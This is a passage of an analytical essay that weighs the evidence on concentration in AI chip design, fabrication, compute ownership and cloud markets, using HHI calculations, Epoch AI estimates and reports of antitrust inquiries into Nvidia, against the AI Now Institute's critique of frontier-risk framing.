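# Evidence on the Concentration of AI Chips, Cloud and Compute, and Its Use Against Frontier-Risk Arguments

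## The concentration argument and the terms it uses

AI companies train their largest models on thousands of specialised chips that work together in data centres. Few firms design these chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and only a handful own large enough data centres. Proponents of the concentration argument hold that this control of AI's inputs by a few firms is a central danger of the technology, and that this danger should guide public policy. Many of them add that governments have paid too much attention to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The main input in dispute is compute, meaning the computing power that trains and runs AI models and the hardware that supplies it.

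The AI Now Institute, a US research group founded in 2017 that studies the social effects of AI, has done the most to develop the argument, mainly through the work of Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Jai Vipra. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute and now runs the messaging service Signal, wrote the essay that much of the later work builds on.

### How the argument developed

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute held by a few corporations, and owed little to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Whittaker's chief worry was that academics who need corporate resources to study AI are badly placed to criticise the corporations. Whittaker compared their position with that of American scientists who depended on military money during the Cold War.

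Several members of AI Now advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition agencies, on AI from 2021 until the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), the report that followed in April 2023, turned a complaint about research into a programme for regulators. Its executive summary contains the slogan "There is no AI without Big Tech" and traces the dominance of the large companies to three advantages: behavioural data, computing power, and a geopolitical story in which American AI firms are national assets that the state must never restrain. It describes start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that rent servers from the large companies and hope to be bought by one of them.

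Big Tech here usually means Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. The slogan therefore leaves out two companies that matter a great deal to the argument, the chip designer Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. A second 2023 publication, Vipra and Myers West's *Computational Power and AI*, filled this gap by going through the hardware supply chain piece by piece, with figures for each. It described compute as "profoundly monopolized at key points".

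In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, sided with Altman and offered to hire any staff who wanted to leave, and Altman soon returned. Two weeks later MIT Technology Review published an essay by Kak, Myers West and Whittaker (2023), *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, which treated the affair as proof that commercial arrangements like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI give large companies profound control over AI's course. The affair supports only the narrower claim that Microsoft had enough leverage to make the dismissal too damaging to sustain. By the essay's own account, the decision apparently took Microsoft by surprise, and the company gained a non-voting board seat only afterwards.

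Kak, Myers West and Whittaker also argued that open-source AI offers no escape from concentration, because many open projects run on compute credits or revenue-sharing deals with the same companies. They argued that governments cannot be counted on either, because their policies often entrench the incumbents. As an example, they cited Microsoft's announcement of a £2.5 billion investment in British cloud infrastructure while the UK competition regulator was investigating the cloud market. They called it a clear attempt to blunt the investigation, but the only evidence they gave of this motive was the timing.

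By then, people outside AI Now also supported the argument. Courtney Radsch drew a similar lesson from the OpenAI affair in her Guardian article *The real story of the OpenAI debacle*, blaming "the tyranny of big tech" and the dangers of monopoly capitalism. Barry Lynn and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, were among the outside contributors to AI Now's next large report, *Artificial Power* by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), published in June.

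By the time of that report, OpenAI no longer had an exclusive partnership with Microsoft, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that needed far less compute to train. The AI Now Institute nevertheless found that the leading players had hardly changed in two years, and listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that finding if they are seen as extensions of the companies that fund them. But if they are independent competitors, half the list consists of firms founded in 2015 or later.

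### The supply chain, from chips to applications

An AI product reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and a developer's position differs at each link.

*Chip design.* An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. A developer must buy chips or, more often, rent time on somebody else's. It also needs software to use them. Switching is hard partly because code that runs well on one maker's chips can take a lot of work to run well on another's.

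*Fabrication.* Nvidia designs chips but relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Most AI developers buy nothing from TSMC, so they depend on it only indirectly, and problems there affect them through higher prices or longer waits. A developer that designs its own chip to avoid Nvidia still has to find a fabricator, and very few can do the work.

*Data centres and cloud.* Training a model on thousands of chips requires a data centre to house, power, cool and connect them. Companies that own data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers, and several of them rent out capacity as a cloud service. Model developers need that capacity for the training run, which is the computation that produces a model, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests and continues for as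 long as the model has users. The hyperscalers themselves buy chips in a tight market. Vipra and Myers West noted that Microsoft had begun to list GPU availability as a risk factor in its annual reporting.

*Models.* Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, takes data and scarce engineers as well as compute. A company that does not train its own model can pay for access to someone else's. It can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and then it needs only the hardware to run it.

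*Applications.* Chatbots, coding assistants and AI features in office software are at the end of the chain. Their makers need a model and a route to customers, and that route often runs through a search engine, an office suite or a cloud company's marketplace. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of AI Now Institute's 2025 report, relies heavily on control of these routes in its argument. The chapter argues that if models become cheap and interchangeable, the advantage passes to whoever already has the users.

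Some companies occupy several links. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains frontier models and puts them into products that billions of people use, leaving only fabrication to other companies. Anthropic trains frontier models and sells applications, but has relied on Amazon and Google for money and compute. The claim that "AI is concentrated" can be true of some links but not others.

### Three claims inside the argument

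The texts conflate three claims that require different evidence. We can call them the dependence claim, the power claim and the priority claim.

The dependence claim is that AI developers rely on a few suppliers and cannot readily do without them. In a remark that appears in AI Now Institute's *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence*, Myers West said that anyone building AI at a meaningful scale will depend on resources that a few firms hold, and that "There really isn't a path out of it." Market shares, contract terms and the cost of switching suppliers all bear on this claim. A laboratory that can shift its work among three clouds depends on cloud companies as a class, but not on any one of them. It is in a much stronger position than a laboratory tied to a single provider, though a weaker one than if it owned the hardware.

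According to the AI Now Institute, the cloud companies win if compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if models become more efficient, because cheaper AI leads to more use. Both may be right, but this makes the dependence claim harder to test, since an efficient new model cannot by itself count against it. Testing the claim requires looking at whether new suppliers appear and what happens to prices and contract terms.

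Proponents of the power claim go further and argue that dependence lets the suppliers decide what gets built. According to *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, large companies use venture investments to steer start-ups' research. They also give start-ups and academics cloud credits (free or discounted cloud use), which lead them to build on the giver's own models.

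*Irresponsible AI*, a review by Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), collects figures from earlier studies on industry's influence on research. At NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, the share of papers with an author from a big technology company rose from 13 percent in 2008/09 to 47 percent in 2018/19. The share of new PhDs in AI-related fields at US and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 70 percent in 2020. These figures show where researchers work and who pays them, but not what the same people would have studied elsewhere. They also end before the release of ChatGPT.

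The most interesting version of the power claim is that large companies steer the direction of the whole field. Vipra and Myers West borrow from the computer scientist Sara Hooker the idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it happens to suit the available machines. Very large models suit companies that own very large data centres, so those companies have an incentive to keep the field building them. A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that scale worked. In the AI Now Institute's own history, the technology giants moved in around 2012, as it became clear that more data and compute brought substantial gains. If the technical result came first and the investment followed, the fit between big models and big data centres is weak evidence that the cloud companies chose the direction, though they may be narrowing the alternatives now.

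The priority claim is that regulators and the public should focus on corporate power rather than hypothetical future systems. In 2023 the AI Now Institute wanted AI treated as something already shaping the world, not as "a philosophical futurist exercise". By 2025 its criticism was sharper. Its chapter *The AGI Mythology* calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and vague that it excuses almost any cost. AGI is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. The chapter argues that talk of existential risk has much the same effect, because such talk makes flawed systems look all-powerful and feeds the idea of an arms race with China, which strengthens the companies it is supposed to restrain.

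This criticism is aimed at frontier-risk framing, the view that AI policy should centre on severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable present and future models. Its proponents argue that such models could help someone build a biological weapon or cripple essential infrastructure, or could come to act against human intentions in ways that nobody can reverse. They also argue that society has to guard against such harm beforehand because it may not get a second chance. Holding this view does not commit a person to a position on how many companies should build the models, so they can also think there are too few.

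Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described the public debate as a battle among deeply divided factions, some worried about far-off dangers, some about today's chatbots and deepfakes, and some moved by business revenue. The priority claim relies on that description. It also combines a judgement about how much attention policymakers have to spend, a causal claim about who gains from talk of catastrophe, and an assessment of what AI can do, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right. The assessment of AI goes out of date fastest. *The AGI Mythology* relied on the weaknesses of the models of early 2025, and a change in capability can undo that part of the case without changing any market share. The other two claims could also be true without the priority claim following from them.

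### Measuring concentration

A firm's market share is its percentage of a market's total. The simplest measure of concentration adds up the shares of the largest few firms, usually three or four. This is easy to understand but doesn't show how those firms compare in size. For example, two invented markets each have three leaders and ten small firms with 1 percent each. The leaders have 30 percent each in the first market, and 70, 10 and 10 percent in the second. Their combined share is 90 percent in both, but a customer who falls out with the largest firm is much worse off in the second.

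The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, picks up the difference by squaring each firm's share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's percentage market share, s₂ is the second's, and so on through all n firms. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index is close to zero when there are many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. The two invented markets score 2,710 and 5,110.

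US competition authorities use the index to screen mergers. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the first of the Merger Guidelines that the department and the FTC issued in 2023, calls a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. A market split equally among five firms has an HHI of 2,000, and one split equally among six has an HHI of 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, because (a + b)² replaces a² + b², so a firm with 20 percent that buys one with 5 percent adds 200 points. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, but the higher the figures, the stronger the evidence they need.

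Some firms' market shares can be enough to show that a market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, even if a source doesn't give the rest. One firm with 43 percent is enough, since 43² is 1,849. Three firms with a combined 75 percent are also enough, because the lowest possible contribution, from an equal split, is 3 × 25², or 1,875.

The cut-off is a convention that the agencies have changed over time. The 1982 guidelines used 1,800. In 2010 the agencies raised the level for the presumption to 2,500, combined with an increase of more than 200 from the merger, and in 2023 they returned to 1,800. The Congressional Research Service (2024) considered it an open question whether courts would give market structure as much independent weight as the agencies now do. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC under the second Trump administration, announced in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines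 remained in effect. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* attacked this decision for putting market shares ahead of consumer welfare.

The presumption also applies only to mergers. A company that reaches an 80 percent share by selling better chips does not trigger it, even though the HHI in its market is then at least 6,400. Much of the concentration in AI has come from growth and contracts, so in those cases the 1,800 threshold describes how concentrated a market is but has no legal effect of its own.

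To interpret a market share, one needs to know the market, the unit and the date. Suppose that a chip maker sells 80 of every 100 AI chips on the open market, while cloud companies make another 60 for their own use. Its share is 80 percent of chips sold but 50 percent of chips made. If its chips are faster than the rest, its share of computing capacity is higher than its share of chips, and if they are more expensive, its share of revenue is higher too. The date matters because a share of last quarter's sales can be quite different from a share of the chips already installed. Some figures resemble market shares but measure something else. Google has said that 70 percent of generative AI start-ups use its cloud, a number that Vipra and Myers West advise treating with skepticism. Even if it is accurate, a start-up can use several clouds, so the equivalent figures for Google and its rivals could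 add up to well over 100 percent.

Concentration describes the sizes of firms in a market, while market power is a firm's ability to keep prices up or let quality slip without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A high market share is a reason to suspect market power, but a leading firm whose customers can easily leave may have little. The 2023 guidelines let the agencies treat share as a substitute for direct evidence of market power to some extent. Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* explains that the agencies may show that a merging firm is dominant with either direct evidence of power over price or quality or a share of at least 30 percent.

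Unlawful conduct is a further finding, normally made by a court or competition authority under a specific law. US law prohibits getting or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but not merely having one. A federal court found in 2024 that Google had broken this rule in internet search. AI Now reasonably cites that judgment to show how Google can place its AI in front of captive users. However, the judgment covers search and search advertising, and the court did not find that anyone had monopolised AI chips, cloud services or models.

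## Who makes AI chips and who owns them

The best evidence for the dependence claim comes from hardware. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West wrote that only Nvidia, AMD and Intel designed the most advanced GPUs. They called Nvidia the undisputed leader and said its nearest rivals were at least a year behind. Customers were paying $300,000 to $400,000 for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips and still had to wait for delivery.

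### CUDA, TSMC and ASML

Nvidia leads partly because of its software. Its CUDA platform lets programmers use GPUs for general computing as well as graphics, and developers have built many code libraries around it. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, covered much less. Vipra and Myers West therefore described CUDA as a barrier to entry.

Vipra and Myers West also reported developments that could weaken this barrier. PyTorch, a toolkit that Meta developed and then handed to the Linux Foundation, works on many makers' chips but isn't tuned for any particular one. OpenAI had written Triton, an alternative to CUDA, though at the time it ran only on Nvidia's GPUs. The start-up MosaicML had come close to matching Nvidia's performance on AMD hardware. Vipra and Myers West still expected switching costs to remain at least moderately high, because engineering teams would have to learn the new software.

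Events since then suggest that a rich company can manage without CUDA. Google's frontier models run on its own TPUs. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's computing fleet, measured by power, at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, and most of the figures below come from its work. Anthropic, however, has money, specialist engineers and a chip supplier eager to help, so we can infer little from its example about a university group or a ten-person start-up.

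China provides evidence that buyers can leave CUDA when they must. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West cited experts who thought the loss of CUDA would be the hardest part of the US export controls for China to overcome. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Chinese customers had little choice, because tighter US controls had halted Nvidia's official exports. Their switch doesn't show how difficult or expensive the move was, or whether they would have made it voluntarily.

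Customers have fewer chip manufacturers to choose from than designers. Vipra and Myers West put TSMC's share of revenue from the most advanced chips at roughly 70 to 80 percent, with Samsung and Intel about a year behind. TSMC made the high-end chips of both Nvidia and AMD, so a customer who switched between them would still depend on the same factories. Google was also about to move its TPUs from Samsung to TSMC. Vipra and Myers West contradict themselves by calling TSMC the only company capable of making 3-nanometre chips, then the newest generation, while reporting elsewhere that Samsung was also making them, with varying success. TSMC's dominance is enough for their argument even if Samsung made these chips too, since a 70 percent share alone gives an HHI of at least 4,900.

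A new manufacturer would need a fabrication plant, which cost around $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. To make the most advanced chips, it would also have to buy lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. ASML has a monopoly on the kind of machine these chips require, so the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is at its maximum of 10,000.

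The roles of TSMC and ASML in chipmaking support the claim that AI depends on a few firms, though neither company is part of Big Tech. Vipra and Myers West argue that TSMC can decide whose chips get priority, but they give no example of TSMC using this power to steer AI development.

Nvidia reportedly sent its largest allocations of H100s to smaller cloud companies and limited supplies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all developing their own chips. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, got early access in November 2022, and Nvidia invested in it soon afterwards. If the reports are right, Nvidia used its position against the largest technology companies. That would support the claim that a chip supplier has power over its customers, but it would also make it harder to treat the firms at the top of the supply chain as a bloc with a shared interest.

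### How large Nvidia's share is

The chip-design chapter of *Computational Power and AI* doesn't give Nvidia's share of data-centre chips. It gives AMD's share as 20 percent, but only for consumer GPUs, which go into personal computers. People who argue that compute is concentrated often say instead that Nvidia has around 90 percent of GPUs. That may be a fair estimate for GPUs, but it is misleading as a share of "AI chips" or "AI compute", because a great deal of AI now runs on other chips.

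Epoch AI uses a wider denominator. It estimates sales of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, mainly by comparing the sellers' revenue with estimates of average prices. The chips differ greatly in speed, so it then converts them all into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak speed ÷ the H100's peak speed)

Peak speed here means the most 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. Google's recent TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

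Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* contains two numbers that rule out 90 percent as a share of all AI compute. Google holds around 25 percent of the compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of Google's holding consists of TPUs. Multiplying the two gives the TPUs' share of the world total:

0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, or about 19 percent

Even if Nvidia had made every AI chip other than TPUs, it would have had only 81 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The TPU estimate is uncertain, ranging from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents in a world total of about 20 million, but this only moves Nvidia's maximum share to between 77 and 85 percent. Amazon's chips lower that maximum further. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and at about two thirds of an H100 each, they account for nearly 5 percent of the world total.

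Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is roughly 65 percent of the world total of about 20 million.

The 90 percent figure makes more sense for a company that wants to buy chips for its own building. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips and rented out time on them, although Google's partner Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Excluding about 4 million H100-equivalents of TPUs and 0.9 million of Trainium2 leaves about 15 million that could be bought, and Nvidia's 13 million is about 86 percent of that. Nvidia's share is therefore 65 percent for renters and close to 90 percent for buyers, who have far fewer alternatives.

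Nvidia's share is higher still when measured by revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 to 13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, and its figures imply data-centre revenue of about $200 billion for Nvidia. Nvidia accounts for about 94 percent of the two amounts combined. Its share of the two companies' cumulative computing capacity is only about 76 percent, or 13 million H100-equivalents out of 17 million. The comparison is rough, since Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and the capacity figures cover several years. Adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei would also lower Nvidia's revenue share. But we should expect a gap of this kind when one company sells chips at high margins and the other has them made for its own use.

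Nvidia is dominant even with a 65 percent share, which gives an HHI of at least 4,225, more than twice the 1,800 threshold. But mixing the two measures can create a false trend. Comparing Nvidia's 90 percent share of GPUs in one year with its 65 percent share of compute in a later year would show a collapse that never happened, and switching from compute to GPUs would show a false rise.

### Who owns the chips

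Epoch AI calculates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading American owners, though this excludes chips they rent abroad.

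Some sources give a figure of about two thirds instead of 71 percent. The two are compatible if the lower figure covers four companies and omits Oracle, as some lists of hyperscalers do. Oracle bought perhaps 7 percent of Nvidia's AI chips, which comes to between 4 and 5 percent of world compute, and subtracting this from 71 percent leaves roughly two thirds. The difference may therefore reflect which companies are counted rather than a change in ownership.

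Chip makers do not publish a list of who bought what, so Epoch AI has to infer who owns the chips, using a method it describes in detail. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to China. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, are harder to assign.

For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia told investors that its top five cloud and hyperscale customers accounted for slightly over 50 percent of its data-centre revenue. Epoch starts from disclosures like this and divides the revenue among the companies using financial analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, estimated that Microsoft provided 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta 9.3 percent. Data centres brought in about 88 percent of the total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was roughly 21 percent.

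Epoch checks the results against the buyers' reported capital spending (what they spend on buildings and equipment). If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending. Epoch considered this implausible during an AI building boom, so it raised the share to about 13 percent. It then runs the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, and reports the median and a range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results.

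Epoch's ownership estimates are careful, but they rely heavily on a few sentences from Nvidia's earnings calls. In some quarters Nvidia referred to "large cloud service providers", which seems to exclude Meta, and in others to "hyperscalers", which seems to include it. Misreading these terms could shift several percentage points from one group of owners to another. Analysts have published little about Oracle, and Epoch extends estimates of AMD's 2024 customers to 2025 without much new evidence.

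The conversion to H100-equivalents introduces a different kind of error because it uses the speed on a chip's specification sheet. Real performance also depends on memory, connections and software, so two chips with the same rating can do quite different amounts of useful work. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the limit. It is less reliable for inference, where memory often matters more. This error could most affect the estimate of Google's lead over the other owners, because so much of Google's capacity is in chips of a different design.

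Epoch doesn't count the small numbers of chips that Meta and Microsoft make, so its figure for the hyperscalers' share may be slightly too low. It also leaves out chips smuggled into China. One estimate that Epoch cites is that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite the export controls. Most were probably no faster than an H100, so counting them would raise China's share by only about half a percentage point.

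The rise from 63 to 71 percent is less certain than the level. Epoch's data on Nvidia's chips begin in 2022, but its data on TPUs begin only in 2023, so the total for early 2024 leaves out older TPUs, all of which belonged to Google. This omission matters less in late 2025, because newer chips far outnumber the missing ones, so it may explain some of the apparent rise.

By the HHI, the measure that competition authorities use, ownership of AI chips falls below the 1,800 line, while chip design, fabrication and lithography are all far above it. Google's 25 percent share contributes 625 points. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11 to 12 percent, which adds about 130. The other three large owners together hold about 35 percent, and none is larger than Google, so the total for all five is between about 1,150 and 1,500. The many smaller owners add little. This comparison is only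 a guide, because the world's stock of chips is not a market in which companies compete for customers. Concentration in the markets where the owners do compete, such as cloud services, depends on their shares of those markets.

Concentration among chip makers and among chip owners can also move in opposite directions. Every TPU that Google installs reduces Nvidia's share of chip making and increases the hyperscalers' share of ownership. Google's and Amazon's own chips already account for about a third of the five companies' holdings. If the two companies stop depending on Nvidia, chip design will become less concentrated, but AI Now will have more reason to worry about the cloud companies.

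### Who uses the chips

Leading AI developers often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips, but they have to share them with advertising systems, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

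Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
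| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch estimates how many chips this could run from the power needs of Nvidia's servers and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. It also makes a second estimate from the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute during the year and the going price of a GPU-hour. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first result.

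The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, because the main source is a memo to OpenAI's investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked to those investors, so Epoch widens the range. A large campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana also held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Anthropic was renting a good deal more elsewhere. A total of around a million H100-equivalents or more is therefore plausible even without the memo.

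Google DeepMind's compute is the hardest to estimate. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes compute used by outside customers and by companies paying to use Google's Gemini models. The other half includes compute for the systems that choose search results and advertisements. Although Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, we cannot tell whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more available.

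The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) concluded that the five together probably used less than half of the world's total. That is likely, but it depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and many of these were still in crates or half-built data centres. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38 percent of them; if it takes six months, about 12 million were running and their share was 51 percent.

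Some of the rest trains and runs models from smaller developers, or answers requests with open-weight models. Some supports work on video, biology and robotics, and a large part runs the recommender systems that decide what people see on Instagram or YouTube. Not all of this compute is available for a new competitor to rent. Meta, for example, earns a great deal from its recommender systems and is unlikely to switch them off so that it can rent the chips to a start-up.

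These figures give the concentration argument mixed support. They support the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies' hardware. They give less support to the idea that owning hardware determines who can compete, since OpenAI owned almost none and may still have used more than anyone else. The owners have also been willing to supply their rivals. Google rents compute to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. In 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year.

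Cloud providers profit whichever AI developer wins and can refuse to renew a contract, as a defender of the argument could point out. But the developers have become very large customers with several providers to choose from. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in early 2026, on top of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Nvidia's annual report mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" whose cloud purchases contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch thinks this is very likely OpenAI. Nvidia is also exposed to the loss of a large customer, because it gets more than half of its data-centre revenue from five customers and several of them are designing chips to replace its own.

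The use of compute could become much more concentrated over the next few years. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the total and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. Epoch offers this as an illustration, and the trend would run into practical limits well before then. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already heading for an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and the two companies could only keep up their growth by taking capacity from everyone else or by paying for an even faster expansion. If they succeeded, the most important concentration in compute might be among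 the firms that rent it, which would not show up in ownership figures.

### Antitrust inquiries into Nvidia

Authorities in the United States, France and China have open investigations into how Nvidia sells its chips and uses its money. None has published a final decision.

The US Department of Justice began investigating Nvidia under President Biden. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes an inquiry into Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other firms and its sales practices, including whether it pressured buyers. The sales practices are the most relevant to the power claim, because a supplier that can punish customers for trying other chips has power over them beyond the appeal of its product. The department has declined to comment, so the public account relies on unnamed sources. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials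 over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported in late October 2026 that the broader investigation was continuing. Two weeks later, Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor: US-Justiz ermittelt auch kartellrechtlich gegen Nvidia*, relayed a report of three Justice Department proceedings that might involve Nvidia, only one of them about competition.

In 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, an AI chip start-up, and hired its founder and other top executives without buying the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reported that officials were examining whether Nvidia chose this form to avoid a merger review. Stanciuc gives the price as $20 billion, while Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, gives $17 billion. A deal like this can weaken a competitor as much as a takeover would,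 but if the law treats it only as licensing and hiring, the merger presumption based on market shares does not apply.

The other deal is Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models and data. Nvidia agreed to the deal in September 2026, promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. According to Stan, officials want to know whether Nvidia would gain control of an important way models reach users, and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals. AI Now has raised a similar concern about distribution, but mostly about companies like Google and Microsoft.

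LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's financing for smaller cloud companies that buy its chips could expose it to an antitrust suit. Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* reported that the White House confirmed in November that President Trump had been involved in the Nvidia board's decision to reinstate Huang as chief executive. Given that involvement, if the Justice Department drops the case, critics will reasonably wonder whether it did so because of the evidence.

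France may reach a decision first. Investigators raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023 during a wider inquiry into cloud computing, and the competition authority later opened a case on Nvidia itself. In July 2026 its general rapporteur, Umberto Berkani, told reporters that the investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority had already warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA in a 2024 market study. A ruling could be an early sign of how Europe will police AI chips. It would be especially useful if it dealt with CUDA, since it could distinguish customers who stay because the software is good from those who stay because Nvidia has made it hard to leave.

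The Chinese case has formally advanced the furthest but is the least useful for the concentration argument. It stems from Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking technology lets thousands of processors work together. *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) reports that China's market regulator approved the purchase in April 2020 with seven conditions, two of them confidential. The public conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and to keep its products compatible with rivals' products.

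The regulator opened an inquiry in December 2024 and has preliminarily found that Nvidia broke both the antimonopoly law and the terms of the approval. 中财网's *英伟达为获收购批准承诺关键技术不移美国* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the regulator had still not published a final result. Nvidia has told investors that the dispute is about its compliance with US export controls, which led it to supply China with less powerful products. If that is right, China required Nvidia to sell products that the US forbade it to sell there. A final ruling against Nvidia would then mainly be evidence of the conflict between the two governments, and would provide little evidence about whether Nvidia has used its market power to shut out competitors.

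## Cloud market shares and official cloud investigations

Official investigations into cloud computing are further along than those into Nvidia. British regulators spent almost three years investigating the cloud market and in July 2025 published findings directly relevant to the claim that AI developers depend on a few suppliers.

### Revenue shares and the HHI

In 2023 Vipra and Myers West described cloud computing as a market "well known to exhibit a high degree of concentration". They supported this with a table of worldwide shares for the first quarter of that year: 32 percent for Amazon Web Services (AWS), 23 percent for Microsoft Azure and 10 percent for Google Cloud. They took the numbers from *AWS, Microsoft, Google's Cloud Market Share Q1 2023* in the trade publication CRN, which got them from Synergy Research Group, a firm that estimates how much technology companies earn in each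 market.

The three companies' contribution to the HHI is:

32² + 23² + 10² = 1,024 + 529 + 100 = 1,653

Other companies held the remaining 35 percent, and none had more than 10 percent. They could add at most 325 points to the HHI, if three companies had 10 percent each and one had 5. The HHI was therefore between 1,653 and 1,978, a range that includes the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, 1,800.

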